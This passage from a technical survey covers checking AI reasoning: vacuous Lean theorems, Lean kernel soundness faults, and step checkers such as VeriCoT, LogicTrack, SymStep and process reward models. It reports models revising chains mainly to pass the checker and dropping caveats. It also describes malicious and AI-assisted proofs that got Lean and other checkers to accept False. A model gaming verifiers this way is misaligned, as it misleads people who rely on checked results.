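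A more recent prover has a different way to reject a theorem. The instructions in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) allow the model to disprove a statement instead of proving it, preferably by negating the whole theorem with its hypotheses included. This works for a false theorem with a counterexample, but never for a vacuous one, because a vacuous theorem is true. The difference between the goals is easy to miss:

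| What the prover tries to prove | Sound theorem with consistent hypotheses | Vacuous theorem | False theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion, from the hypotheses | possible | possible | impossible |
| False, from the hypotheses | impossible | possible | impossible |
| The negated conclusion, from the hypotheses | impossible | possible | only if the conclusion fails in every case |
| The negation of the whole theorem | impossible | impossible | possible |

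Only an attempt to prove False singles out vacuous theorems. The "corrected" determinant theorem shows why the last two rows differ. D² is 154 for some values of a, b and c but not for others, so the hypotheses establish neither the conclusion nor its negation, but one counterexample is enough to prove the negation of the whole theorem.

If the model finds no proof of False during hypothesis rejection, the hypotheses may be consistent, or the model may not be good enough to find the contradiction. The 2024 prover had 7 billion parameters and solved about half of a set of competition problems, so its failure to prove False is weak evidence that harder hypotheses are consistent.

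The test also misses hypotheses that conflict in every case except a trivial one. In an example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, a problem lists increasing numbers a₁ to aₙ and then defines one more entry as equal to a₁, so that the list wraps around. The Lean version requires the whole list to be increasing, including the extra entry, which is impossible whenever *n* is at least 1. But it also allows *n* = 0, when the list has a single entry and nothing conflicts. Nobody can therefore derive False from these hypotheses, even though they exclude every case the problem was about.

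Contradictory hypotheses are sometimes intentional. The usual way to show that the square root of 2 is irrational is to assume that p² = 2q² for whole numbers p and q, with q not zero, and derive a contradiction. In Lean, a theorem can state these assumptions as hypotheses and False as its conclusion. Hypothesis rejection would discard this valid theorem.

### Replacing the goal with an opaque statement

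In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) check a finished proof by replacing the theorem's conclusion with VacQ, a statement about which Lean has no information, and running the same proof again. An ordinary proof should fail, because it establishes the original conclusion and not VacQ. If Lean still accepts the proof, it never depended on the theorem's conclusion, and the hypotheses are most likely contradictory.

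The CombiBench proof would fail this check. Its sixth step replaces the goal with False, so the same proof works whether the conclusion concerns ubiquitous words or VacQ.

Mei and Douglas developed the check while translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work published by the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. Entry 7.13.5 concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), which has infinitely many zeros in the first quadrant of the complex plane, where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The entry orders these zeros by increasing absolute value and gives approximate formulas for the positions of those far along the list.

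The Lean version assumed a sequence of numbers with four properties:

- Each number is a zero of C.
- Each lies in the first quadrant.
- Their real parts keep increasing.
- The sequence includes every zero in the first quadrant.

The mistake is in the third property, since the source orders the zeros by absolute value. The formulas describe zeros whose real parts keep increasing while their imaginary parts shrink towards 0, so the mistake may look harmless. But if *x* + *iy* is a zero of C, so is its mirror image *y* + *ix*. The formulas put the first zero at roughly 1.7 + 0.3*i*, so its mirror image is at roughly 0.3 + 1.7*i*. The mirror images of later zeros have even smaller real parts, which approach 0.

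The sequence has to include all of these mirror images, but its real parts keep increasing, so no zero can have a smaller real part than the first number in the sequence. A proof can derive the formulas from this contradiction without the mathematics they would otherwise require.

Changing "real parts" to "absolute values" would not fix the theorem. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a sequence that includes both can't have strictly increasing absolute values either. Allowing ties would make the hypotheses consistent but the conclusion false, because the formulas don't fit the mirror images. A correct version would have to leave them out, for example by including only zeros whose real part is larger than their imaginary part.

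In one of Mei and Douglas's other checks, Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the faulty statement from Lean back into English without seeing the code's comments, and GPT-5.5 compared the result with the source. GPT-5.5 judged the translation faithful, as did every other method in their comparison. This fits the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, in which models did badly at detecting the category of error that includes contradictory premises. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.18 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.15, compared with about 0.5 for missing or incorrect assumptions.

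However, Mei and Douglas say that this entry prompted them to develop the opaque-goal check, after a review of the proof had revealed the contradiction. The entry is therefore not an independent test of the check.

### What the opaque-goal check misses

The check only works on theorems that have already been proved, so Mei and Douglas couldn't use it on two of their three outside datasets. On those two, their vacuity test only looked for statements that Lean can prove by trivial methods. Across all three datasets, the vacuity test flagged 39 statements. Thirteen were already labeled "incorrect", expert review found faults in another 5, and 21 were false alarms. Mei and Douglas accept false alarms in exchange for a strict test, but they don't report how well the opaque-goal check works on its own.

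The check can also miss a vacuous proof because of how the proof is written. The conclusion of entry 7.13.5 has two parts, one about the real parts of the zeros and one about the imaginary parts. A proof could split the conclusion into these two parts and then derive each from the contradiction. VacQ has no parts, so the splitting step would fail and Lean would reject the altered proof. The check would then not flag the original proof as vacuous.

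Most importantly, it tests the proof rather than the hypotheses. The difference matters in the example with the nine premises, which contain both a chain from X0 to X5 and the statement not-X2. Suppose someone writes each conclusion as a Lean theorem with all nine premises as hypotheses:

| Conclusion and proof | Trying to prove False | Opaque-goal check |
|---|---|---|
| Y1, from Y0 and its rule | rejects the theorem | passes the proof |
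| X5, from X0 and the chain of rules | rejects the theorem | passes the proof |
| Q, from X2 and not-X2 | rejects the theorem | flags the proof |

Hypothesis rejection handles Y1 the way a reasoner would who stops answering after finding the conflict. The opaque-goal check is more discriminating because it flags only the explosive proof. But it passes both Y1 and X5, even though X5 relies on disputed premises.

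A finished Lean proof contains enough information to tell them apart. Each step refers explicitly to the hypotheses it uses, so a program could extract the dependency records that truth maintenance needs and that a chain of thought usually lacks. The program would still have to find the conflict set to know which of those hypotheses are in doubt.

Both checks also miss theorems that are trivial for other reasons. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists eleven suspicious patterns in statements that models have translated into Lean. In one, the model replaces the theorem's conclusion with "True". In another, it defines the central concept as "True", so every theorem about the concept is easy to prove. The dataset's documentation calls these statements vacuous too, although their hypotheses need not contradict each other.

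### Why no general test exists

We can sometimes determine for certain whether the hypotheses conflict. Deriving False from them proves that they do, and finding one example that satisfies them all proves that they don't. A word that repeats "aab" forever satisfies the corrected CombiBench hypotheses, because its minimal period is 3, which is greater than 2^1. Finding an example is much harder when the hypotheses describe every zero of the Fresnel integral.

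No program can correctly decide, for every Lean theorem, whether the hypotheses are consistent. A hypothesis in Lean can state that a certain computer program eventually stops. This hypothesis is true, and therefore consistent, if the program stops, but nothing can make it true if the program runs forever. A general test of consistency could therefore be used to determine which programs stop, and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. For some hypotheses, a search for a proof of False and a search for an example could both continue forever.

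Where that limit doesn't apply, the difficulty is mathematical. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that recognising a vacuous question can require mathematical insight. In the Fresnel example, it required knowing about the symmetry of the zeros.

### When the fault is in Lean itself

A vacuous proof is correct, and its contradiction comes from one theorem's hypotheses. A fault in the kernel is far more serious because it could let someone prove False from no hypotheses. Every theorem would then be provable, however carefully written.

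| | Contradictory hypotheses | Fault in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof valid? | yes | no |
| Which theorems are affected? | those with these hypotheses | all |
| Would a second, independent checker help? | no, it should accept the proof too | yes, unless it has a fault of its own |
| Remedy | correct the statement | correct Lean and check the proofs again |

On 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a correction for such a fault, which had let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of False "or any other theorem". The kernel had failed to check certain arguments in definitions of data types. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar discovered the fault and demonstrated it with a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture, which is still open, is that any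 positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.) Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance. The developers published a correction within an hour of receiving a short proof of False.

The fault also affected people who used comparator, a program the Lean community recommends for checking untrustworthy proofs. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the same fault, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the fault in Lean and an unrelated fault in nanoda. In a later case, Lean reported that nanoda had accepted the same false proof as the kernel. Using several checkers makes an undetected fault less likely but doesn't rule it out.

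Six days before the July correction, Lean's developers fixed another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That fault did not affect comparator.

Faults outside the kernel can also produce false results. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short proof that Lean marked as correct. The kernel's rules were sound, but the proof exploited a fault in the code Lean uses to extract part of a string. One common route for such errors is a command that lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend restricting this command because it requires the compiler to be correct as well as the kernel.

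They also found at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that the kernel had never checked. Because of a bug, older versions of Lean dropped the theorems without reporting an error, so the proofs appeared to have passed.

If a prover derives False from a theorem's hypotheses, deleting the hypotheses and rerunning the proof can help to distinguish these faults from a vacuous theorem. The CombiBench proof would then fail, because its third step needs the minimality condition. If Lean still accepts a proof of False with no hypotheses, the fault is in Lean or in something the file added, such as a false axiom.

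## Checking each step with a solver: VeriCoT, LogicTrack and SymStep

Lean checks only formal proofs, so a program that checks an ordinary chain of thought with a solver must first translate each step. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this for logic puzzles, tax law and biomedical questions. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translates the steps, and Z3, a widely used solver, tests them.

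VeriCoT keeps a store of accepted statements, which is empty at the start. It handles each step of the chain as follows:

1. It translates the step into a formula. If several attempts fail, it marks the step "untranslatable" and moves on.
2. It tests whether the store refutes the formula, meaning that the store entails the formula's negation. If so, it marks the step "contradiction" and leaves it out of the store.
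3. It tests whether the store entails the formula. If so, the step passes and joins the store.
4. Otherwise, it asks the language model for a supporting premise from the question, a source document or common sense. The premise must be consistent with the store. If the store and the premise together entail the step, the step passes and both join the store. If they don't, the step is "ungrounded".

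A chain passes only if all its steps do.

In Feng and colleagues' main example, the question is whether a boy called Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. A document says that children qualify if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The first step of the chain is that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, which the model can support from the question. The second step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. Nothing in the store connects birth years with ages, so the model supplies the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step passes. The third step is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from the document's rule, because anyone 18 or younger is under 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then needs no further premise.

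Feng and colleagues say that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the second step had wrongly given Charlie's age as "at most 15". But their premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and a 14-year-old satisfies both limits, so the right verdict is "ungrounded". To refute the step, VeriCoT would need a lower limit, such as the rule that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17. That rule would have to be in the store already, because VeriCoT tests for refutation before it searches for premises.

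### What an inconsistent store does to the tests

To test whether the store entails a formula, a solver adds the formula's negation to the store and searches for a situation that makes everything true. If there is none, the store entails the formula. To test whether the store refutes the formula, the solver runs the same search with the formula itself in place of its negation.

If the store is already inconsistent, no situation makes its statements all true, and adding another statement can't create one. Both searches come up empty, so the store both entails and refutes every formula. What happens next depends on which test the checker relies on:

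| Store | The step | Checker that tests only entailment | Checker that tests refutation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | follows from the store | passes it | passes it |
| Consistent | contradicts the store | rejects it | rejects it |
| Consistent | does neither | rejects it | looks for support, or rejects it |
| Inconsistent | anything at all | passes it | rejects it |

Suppose all nine premises of the example with the Xs and Ys are in a checker's store. A checker that tests only entailment passes Y1, X5 and the claim that the moon is made of cheese. A checker that tests refutation first rejects all three, including Y1, which has nothing to do with the conflict. The first checker is more dangerous because its verdicts look like success, as a vacuous proof does in Lean. The second fails visibly, but its user may waste time looking for mistakes in sound steps. Either checker could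 avoid the problem by testing whether the store is consistent before testing a step against it.

VeriCoT runs the refutation test first. To keep its store consistent, it never adds a step that the store refutes, and it adds premises only when a step needs them instead of loading the whole question at the start.

As a result, VeriCoT rejects whichever side of a conflict comes later in the chain, although the order is not evidence of which premise is false. For example, if a chain derives X2 before denying it, VeriCoT rejects the denial, but if the denial comes first, VeriCoT rejects X2.

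A chain that goes from X0 to X5 without mentioning the denial passes completely. Its premises are consistent with each other but leave out some of the question's premises. DeepSeek-R1's answer about the yarn had the same fault. VeriCoT lists the premises it used, so a reader can find the omission by comparing the list with the question.

In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the store lacked a relevant fact. The example was a puzzle about animals, and one reasoning step relied on the claim that the only eating relationship was the mouse eating the tiger. VeriCoT marked this as ungrounded. But the puzzle also includes the fact that the rabbit eats the dog, which contradicts the formula for that step. No step had needed that fact, so it was not in the store, and VeriCoT missed the contradiction.

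### How a contradiction could still get into the store

VeriCoT's published pseudocode has a gap in how it handles ungrounded steps. It records the error but still adds both the step and the attempted premise to the store. Before adding them, it tests each against the store separately, but not the two together.

The store contains Charlie's birth year, but without a rule about ages, that doesn't refute the false claim that he is at most 15. Suppose the language model, in searching for support for this step, supplies the rule that sets a lower limit on his age. The rule is consistent with the store, so it passes its test. It doesn't support the step, so VeriCoT marks the step as ungrounded, but both the rule and the step go into the store. The store now implies that Charlie is at least 17 and at most 15, so it refutes every later step, even a word-for-word quotation of the benefits rule.

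This can't make a bad chain pass, because a chain with an ungrounded step has already failed. The harm comes afterwards, when VeriCoT sends its list of errors to the model for revision, and the list includes steps that were fine. Leaving ungrounded steps out of the store would solve the problem. (Feng and colleagues may have done this in the program itself.)

A second gap would be more serious. Feng and colleagues describe VeriCoT as testing each candidate premise separately against the store and then combining all those that pass. Two candidates can each be consistent with the store and still contradict each other, for example "Charlie was 17 throughout 2023" and "Charlie was 18 throughout 2023". Together they entail any step, so the step would pass without real support. If this happened at the last step, no later step would expose it and the whole chain would pass. The pseudocode closes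 this gap by testing the combined premises against the store.

### What a pass says about the answer

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT on chains from three benchmarks. ProofWriter contains small sets of facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA contains questions about US tax law. Precision is the share of passing chains that end in the right answer. The fourth column is calculated from the published figures.

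| Benchmark | Chains that pass | Precision | Right answers among failing chains | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

Feng and colleagues call passing VeriCoT's check a strong predictor of a right answer, and on ProofWriter it clearly is. On BioASQ and SARA, chains that failed were right almost as often as chains that passed. Only about 86 BioASQ chains and 56 SARA chains passed, so the differences of 4 and 8 points could easily be due to chance. VeriCoT rejects most chains, and on these two benchmarks a user can infer very little about the answer from a rejection.

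Precision also concerns only the final answer, so it doesn't measure how many steps in the passing chains were sound, which a step checker is supposed to establish.

Most passes depend on premises that the language model supplied. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3 per cent on ProofWriter, 2.9 per cent on BioASQ and 0.6 per cent on SARA. A supplied premise can also just restate the step. In one tax example, the step is that a section of the law covers all agricultural labour, and the supporting premise, labelled as common sense, is that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. The solver confirms that the premise entails the step, but this gives no reason to believe either.

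VeriCoT can use another language model to judge premises and catch bad ones. On SARA, this judge rated 83.9 per cent of the common-sense premises acceptable and 77.0 per cent necessary.

Feng and colleagues also let the model revise failing chains using the errors VeriCoT reported. Pass rates rose by 14.9 points on ProofWriter, 8.1 on BioASQ and 10.0 on SARA. Accuracy changed much less, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. So the revisions mainly helped chains pass the check. In the example about agricultural labour, the original chain also noted that there "might be jurisdictional implications", which VeriCoT couldn't translate because it expresses a possibility. The revised chain left this out and passed. The remark wasn't needed in that case, but a model that revises its work until it passes may also remove caveats that matter.

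### LogicTrack: testing the premises of one step

VeriCoT checks a chain after the model has finished it, whereas *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model writes it, so that an early mistake doesn't affect later steps. The model has to set out each step in three parts: the premises it uses, any background assumptions and the conclusion. If a step scores too low, LogicTrack discards it, gives the model a short account of the failure and has the model write a new step.

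The score has two components. The verification mark is 1 if the premises and assumptions entail the conclusion and 0 if they refute it. The fidelity mark is 1 only if the premises come from the problem, the assumptions are acceptable and all of them can be true together. LogicTrack combines the marks as

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The requirement of joint consistency is needed because contradictory premises both entail and refute the conclusion, so they meet the conditions for both verification marks. Since they get 0 for fidelity, their score is at most 1 − λ. A step needs at least 0.8, so LogicTrack rejects contradictory premises as long as λ is more than 0.2.

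Because LogicTrack tests only the premises that a step uses, a conflict elsewhere doesn't affect the result. In the example with nine premises, Y1 passes because Y0 and its rule are consistent. A step that derives Q, the claim about the moon, directly from X2 and not-X2 fails. LogicTrack comes much closer to localising the conflict than either checker with an inconsistent store.

But the three-line proof of explosion still gets through if the model writes it as separate steps. Suppose that LogicTrack has already accepted X2, which follows from X0 and the first two rules, and that not-X2 is one of the problem's premises:

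| Conclusion | Premises of the step | Are the premises consistent? | Do they entail the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 or Q | X2 | yes | yes |
| Q | "X2 or Q" and not-X2 | yes | yes |

The second step's premises are consistent because they no longer include X2. They are all true if X2 is false and Q is true. Both steps therefore pass, and LogicTrack accepts that the moon is made of cheese.

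To block this, the program would have to trace each conclusion back to the original premises and check that those are consistent, as de Kleer's labels do. Q depends on X0, the first two rules and not-X2, which cannot all be true. A language model is unlikely to write the cheese proof by accident, but ordinary chains can fail in a similar way. If a chain contains totals of both 12 and 8 after a silent bypass, one step may combine a result based on the 12 with a result based on the 8 without mentioning either total.

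LogicTrack can also accept a step that failed its test. If two attempts fail, it keeps the better-scoring one so that the model can continue. Later steps may then rely on a conclusion that failed the test.

### LogicTrack's gains and losses

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight benchmarks. In the table, a chain is fully verified if all its steps passed the solver's tests:

| Model | Right answers, ordinary chain | Right answers, LogicTrack | Right and fully verified, ordinary chain | Right and fully verified, LogicTrack |
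|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% | 81.1% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 78.5% | 21.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% | 70.4% | 26.1% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 56.8% | 9.2% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6% | 52.8% | 18.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3% | 70.6% | 16.3% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0% | 75.1% | 23.8% | 41.4% |

The steps improved much more consistently than the answers. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the share of unverified steps fell in 52, while accuracy rose in 29, fell in 18 and stayed the same in 9. Some of the improvement in the steps also comes from how Hu and colleagues measured it, since LogicTrack regenerates steps until they pass and the solver then counts how many pass.

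Some large changes don't show in the averages. On ProofWriter, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 54 to 80 per cent, which accounts for about half of all its additional right answers. On LogiQA, a test of reading and logic, its accuracy fell from 62 to 55 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 85 to 75 per cent on school science questions. On the tax questions, Gemini's share of unverified steps rose from 55 to 68 per cent.

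With LogicTrack, GPT-4o-mini got every question right on e-SNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another. That looks too good, since no other model got more than 69 per cent, with or without LogicTrack. GPT-4o-mini also translated the steps and judged the premises in all these experiments, so it would be worth checking whether information about the answer leaked through the feedback.

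In an ablation on the tax questions, Hu and colleagues used each component of the score alone. The verification mark produced nearly all the improvement in the steps. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of unverified steps fell from 33 to 16 per cent with verification alone, and to 11 per cent with both components. Llama 3.1 8B had fewer unverified steps without the fidelity mark, 8 per cent rather than 10. This may not be an advantage, because removing the mark also removes the test that keeps out contradictory premises.

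Hu and colleagues then trained three models on about 6,000 reasoning traces from LogicTrack, most of which showed a failed step, a marker for going back and a corrected step. The trained Llama model got 68 per cent of answers right without any solver, 11 points more than LogicTrack got with the untrained model. But when a solver checked its steps, it confirmed a smaller share than before the training on five of the eight benchmarks.

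### SymStep: consistency without entailment

A chain of thought can contradict itself even on a small puzzle. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three people have different drinks and jobs. The chain correctly concludes that Adam is the engineer, but its final answer lists him as the teacher.

SymStep prevents this by allowing only one short claim at a time, such as "Adam, job, Engineer". A program keeps a grid of the values still possible for each person. When it accepts a claim, it crosses the claimed value off for everybody else. If a cell has only one value left, the program fills it in. It rejects any claim that would leave a cell with no possible value.

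The program tests whether a claim is consistent with the earlier ones, but not whether it follows from the clues. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore accept an invented claim. In the solution to one of their puzzles, Alice lives in the red house, Bob in the blue one and Carol in the green one. Suppose the model has correctly placed Bob and then guesses that Carol lives in the red house. The program accepts this and puts Alice in the green house. If the model later works out that Alice lives in the red house, the program rejects this correct claim as a contradiction. The feedback makes the problem worse because the prompt has the program label every accepted claim a "Correct deduction".

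A claim may not have to fit the clues. In the published pseudocode, the grid starts with every value marked as possible, and the program never enters the clues into it. The program would then accept "Bob lives in the green house" as a first claim, even though a clue puts him in the blue house.

A sample transcript suggests that the actual program had more information. After three claims, all about colours, the program sends the model a message that Alice's pet must be the cat. This doesn't follow from the claims alone, but it does when they are combined with the clue that the person in the red house has a cat.

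The transcript comes from SymStep+G, a version that gives a hint after each accepted claim by naming the undecided cell with the fewest possible values. Usmanova and colleagues say the hints list candidates and not the answer, but two hints in the transcript list only one candidate, which is the answer.

Claude Haiku solved 12 of 14 puzzles with SymStep and all 14 with SymStep+G. It solved 2 when it answered directly, and none with an ordinary chain of thought or with Logic-LM, an earlier method in which the model translates the whole puzzle at once into a program for a solver.

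The zero for chains of thought seems doubtful, because it includes easy puzzles with three people. Usmanova and colleagues report that the program they used to read answers missed many from Claude Sonnet, a larger model that writes longer responses. It may also have missed some of Haiku's longer answers. This problem can't have affected SymStep's answers, which come directly from the grid.

An ablation on six of the puzzles, with three runs each, separates the hints from the contradiction reports:

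| Hints | Contradiction reports | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| no | no (ordinary chain of thought) | 0 of 18 |
| no | yes | 13 of 18 |
| yes | no | 18 of 18 |
| yes | yes | 18 of 18 |

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that guidance matters more than verification. Without hints, the model seldom contradicted itself but sometimes repeated itself without making progress. With hints, it made no contradictory claims, so the checker had nothing to reject.

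The 13 puzzles solved without hints don't measure the value of verification either. In those runs, the model also made one claim at a time, and the grid filled in values automatically (about 60 per cent of assignments overall). No run had these two features without contradiction reports or hints. The experiment is good evidence that the hints help, but no evidence that rejecting contradictions does. If hints sometimes contain the answer, some of their benefit comes from the program solving part of the puzzle.

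### Steps that are neither proved nor refuted

The three programs treat an unsupported step differently. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice scored higher than Bob and Charlie, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. A model concluded that Diana scored higher than Bob, which may be true but doesn't follow from the premises.

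A test for consistency alone, like SymStep's, would accept this conclusion. VeriCoT would look for a supporting premise and mark the step as ungrounded if it found none, though a language model could wrongly supply one, such as "Diana scored higher than Alice". LogicTrack gives partial credit to steps that the solver neither proves nor refutes, because some may be valid but too hard for the solver. Whether the step about Diana passes depends on how much credit it gets and on the weight λ.

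A checker that accepts unsupported steps can also run into contradictions later. Once it has stored "Diana scored higher than Bob", a true statement that Bob scored higher contradicts the stored one and looks like the mistake.

### Errors in the translation

Cao and colleagues used a solver to check the steps in chains of thought. It disproved 39.3 per cent of steps in chains with right answers and 52.4 per cent in chains with wrong ones. They take this as evidence that models often reach right answers through invalid reasoning. But the solver tests a formula translated from each step, and a bad translation can make a valid step fail or an invalid one pass. The true share of invalid steps in chains with right answers could therefore be higher or lower than 39.3 per cent.

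When VeriCoT's translator can't express part of a sentence, it marks that part with a formula that asserts False. The program then adds new vocabulary and tries again. In the example about Charlie, the first attempt had no word for age and produced two such formulas, which the second attempt replaced. If one got into the store by mistake, the store would be inconsistent and every later step would fail.

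A case from BioASQ shows how hard it can be to tell a translation error from a real contradiction. The question is whether connexin hemichannels, a type of channel in cell membranes, can be used to deliver drugs, and the right answer is yes. According to one source, certain channels, including these, allow "non-selective passage of molecules up to 1,000 Da" (daltons, a unit of molecular weight). A later conclusion in the chain was that hemichannels let large therapeutic molecules through. VeriCoT added the common-sense premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 Da and reported a contradiction.

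Under the formula for the first statement, no molecule heavier than the limit can enter a hemichannel, which is a natural but strict reading. The channels might let through everything below the limit and, selectively, some larger molecules. According to another passage in the sources, one type of channel, Cx43, is permeable to large molecules. So the contradiction may come from the sources, the translation or the chain's move from one kind of channel to another.

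After VeriCoT's feedback, the model wrote a new chain based on Cx43 channels, and Feng and colleagues report that it passed. According to the new formulas, Cx43 channels let all large molecules through, Cx43 channels are hemichannels, nothing over 1,000 Da can enter a hemichannel, and large molecules weigh more than 1,000 Da. These can all be true only if there are no Cx43 channels or no large molecules. The last step includes the claim that a Cx43 channel exists, so the formulas can all be true only if there are no large molecules.

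The solver is right that the formulas are consistent, but the revised chain contains the same conflict as the original. The Lean problem whose hypotheses conflicted in every case except a trivial one had the same kind of fault. A checker could catch it by adding the obvious fact that large molecules exist and testing again. (The printed premises also don't establish that any Cx43 channel exists, so the last step should have been ungrounded.)

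Cao and colleagues try to filter out bad translations when they prepare training data. A language model writes a small formal program for each step and predicts the program's output. If the actual output is clearly different, they discard the program. If the difference is minor, they have the model rewrite the step to match the output. This catches formulas that don't produce the predicted output, but it won't catch a misreading that affects both the formula and the prediction, such as treating "up to 1,000 Da" as a strict limit.

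A model trained on this data to combine ordinary reasoning with formal checks solved 291 of 500 logic problems, compared with 219 for one trained on ordinary reasoning alone. The gains on mathematics and general questions were similar. These results measure final answers, so they don't show how accurate the translations were.

The best way to diagnose a contradiction is to look at the statements that produce it. A solver such as Z3 can report a contradictory subset of the statements it was given, though not always the smallest possible one. In the hemichannel example, this subset contains the size limit, the premise about the weight of large molecules and the claim that they can enter. From these three statements, a biologist could see that the size limit is the doubtful one. Reporting only a contradiction in the last step would suggest that the last step is wrong. VeriCoT's explanation in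 this case includes the two weights, which is nearly as helpful as listing the three statements.

SymStep's messages describe a conflict without identifying the earlier claims that contributed to it. For example, the message "assigning Cat to Alice leaves Bob.pet with no valid values" doesn't show which claims ruled out Bob's other pets. If one of those claims was invented, the message points the model to Alice's assignment instead of the invented claim.

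### Suppositions in a proof by contradiction

A proof by contradiction states something in order to refute it, and a step checker can easily mistake this for an error. In the earlier proof, a reasoner supposed X0, derived X2 from it by the first two rules and rejected X0 because not-X2 was a premise. If VeriCoT treated the supposition as an ordinary claim and followed its published pseudocode, it would report three errors:

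| Step | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose X0 | ungrounded | no premise supports X0 |
| Then X1 | passes | follows from X0 and the first rule |
| Then X2 | passes | follows from X1 and the second rule |
| But X2 is false | contradiction | X2 is in the store |
| So X0 is false | contradiction | X0 is in the store |

The program would reject a true premise and the correct conclusion while keeping the supposition. If it left ungrounded steps out of the store, the last two steps would pass, but the middle two would fail for lack of support.

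Loading all the premises first doesn't help. The rules and not-X2 already entail that X0 is false, so a checker that tests refutation first would reject the supposition immediately. This would happen in every successful proof by contradiction, because the proof works only if the other premises refute the supposition.

A checker therefore has to treat "suppose X0" as the start of a temporary line of reasoning. Copying the store, adding X0 to the copy and testing the following steps there doesn't work when all the premises are loaded, because X0 makes the copy inconsistent. An inconsistent store entails every statement, including X1 and X2, so every step passes the test.

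Testing each step against only the premises it uses, as LogicTrack does, avoids this. X1 follows from X0 and the first rule, which are consistent, and X2 follows from X1 and the second rule. An unrelated claim about the moon would fail because neither rule supports it. When the chain reaches both X2 and not-X2, the checker should first confirm that the other premises are consistent without X0 and that the contradiction depends on X0. It should then end the supposition, discard everything that depends on it and add only not-X0 to the store.

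Another option is to translate each line as a conditional, so that "then X1" becomes "if X0 then X1". Every line of the proof then follows from the ordinary premises, and the checker needs no temporary store. But "if X0 then the moon is made of cheese" also follows, because the premises entail that X0 is false. This method can therefore confirm the conclusion but can't distinguish sensible intermediate steps from silly ones.

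None of the three programs lets a model suppose something just to see what follows. LogicTrack's prompt requires every premise to be a fact from the problem or an earlier conclusion, and explicitly excludes the hypothesis in the question. SymStep allows only claims that a person has or lacks some value, and its pseudocode has no way to withdraw a claim, so a model that tries putting Carol in the red house cannot undo it.

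Adding suppositions would also make translation harder, because the translator would have to recognise where each one begins and ends. "Suppose Charlie is 22" is easy to spot, but people also write "then he'd be 22, which is too old" without marking it as a supposition. If the translator misses the supposition, Charlie's age goes into the store as a fact.

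## Checking steps with a trained model

Developers train a process reward model to check a chain of thought by scoring each step. The model reads the problem and solution in ordinary language, without translating them into formulas. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses for such models: choosing among finished solutions, guiding a search through unfinished ones, and rewarding good steps while training another model.

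### How steps get their labels

Training a process reward model requires many steps labelled right or wrong. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, a widely used set of solutions to mathematics problems. Because labelling by hand is slow and expensive, developers also produce labels automatically. In one method, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the model reaches the right answer.

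This method measures whether the model can still succeed after the step, not whether the step is true. Gemma 2 9B recovered from about 96 per cent of the errors that Jia and Mu planted in grade-school problems, mostly without comment, so the method would label many of those false steps good.

Another method has a language model judge the steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that showing the model the right answer distorts its labels, because it then approves flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in solutions that don't. Having the model judge the steps several times without the answer, then labelling each step by vote, worked better. The resulting labels agreed with human labels on 89 per cent of 788 steps, compared with 76 per cent for a single judgement.

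Many datasets mark only the first error in each chain. In ProcessBench, a common test for these models, the model has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none (*Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, 2026). Marking one step per chain saves work and avoids having to decide how to label a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. Researchers who need a label for every step can count everything after the first error as incorrect, as *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) does.

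A short example shows what this convention hides. Mia has 5 apples, buys 3 more and gives 2 away. The question is whether she has enough left to give one to each of five friends.

| Step | Does it follow from what it relies on? | Is it true? | Label under the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mia starts with 5 apples | yes | yes | correct |
| 2. She buys 3 more | yes | yes | correct |
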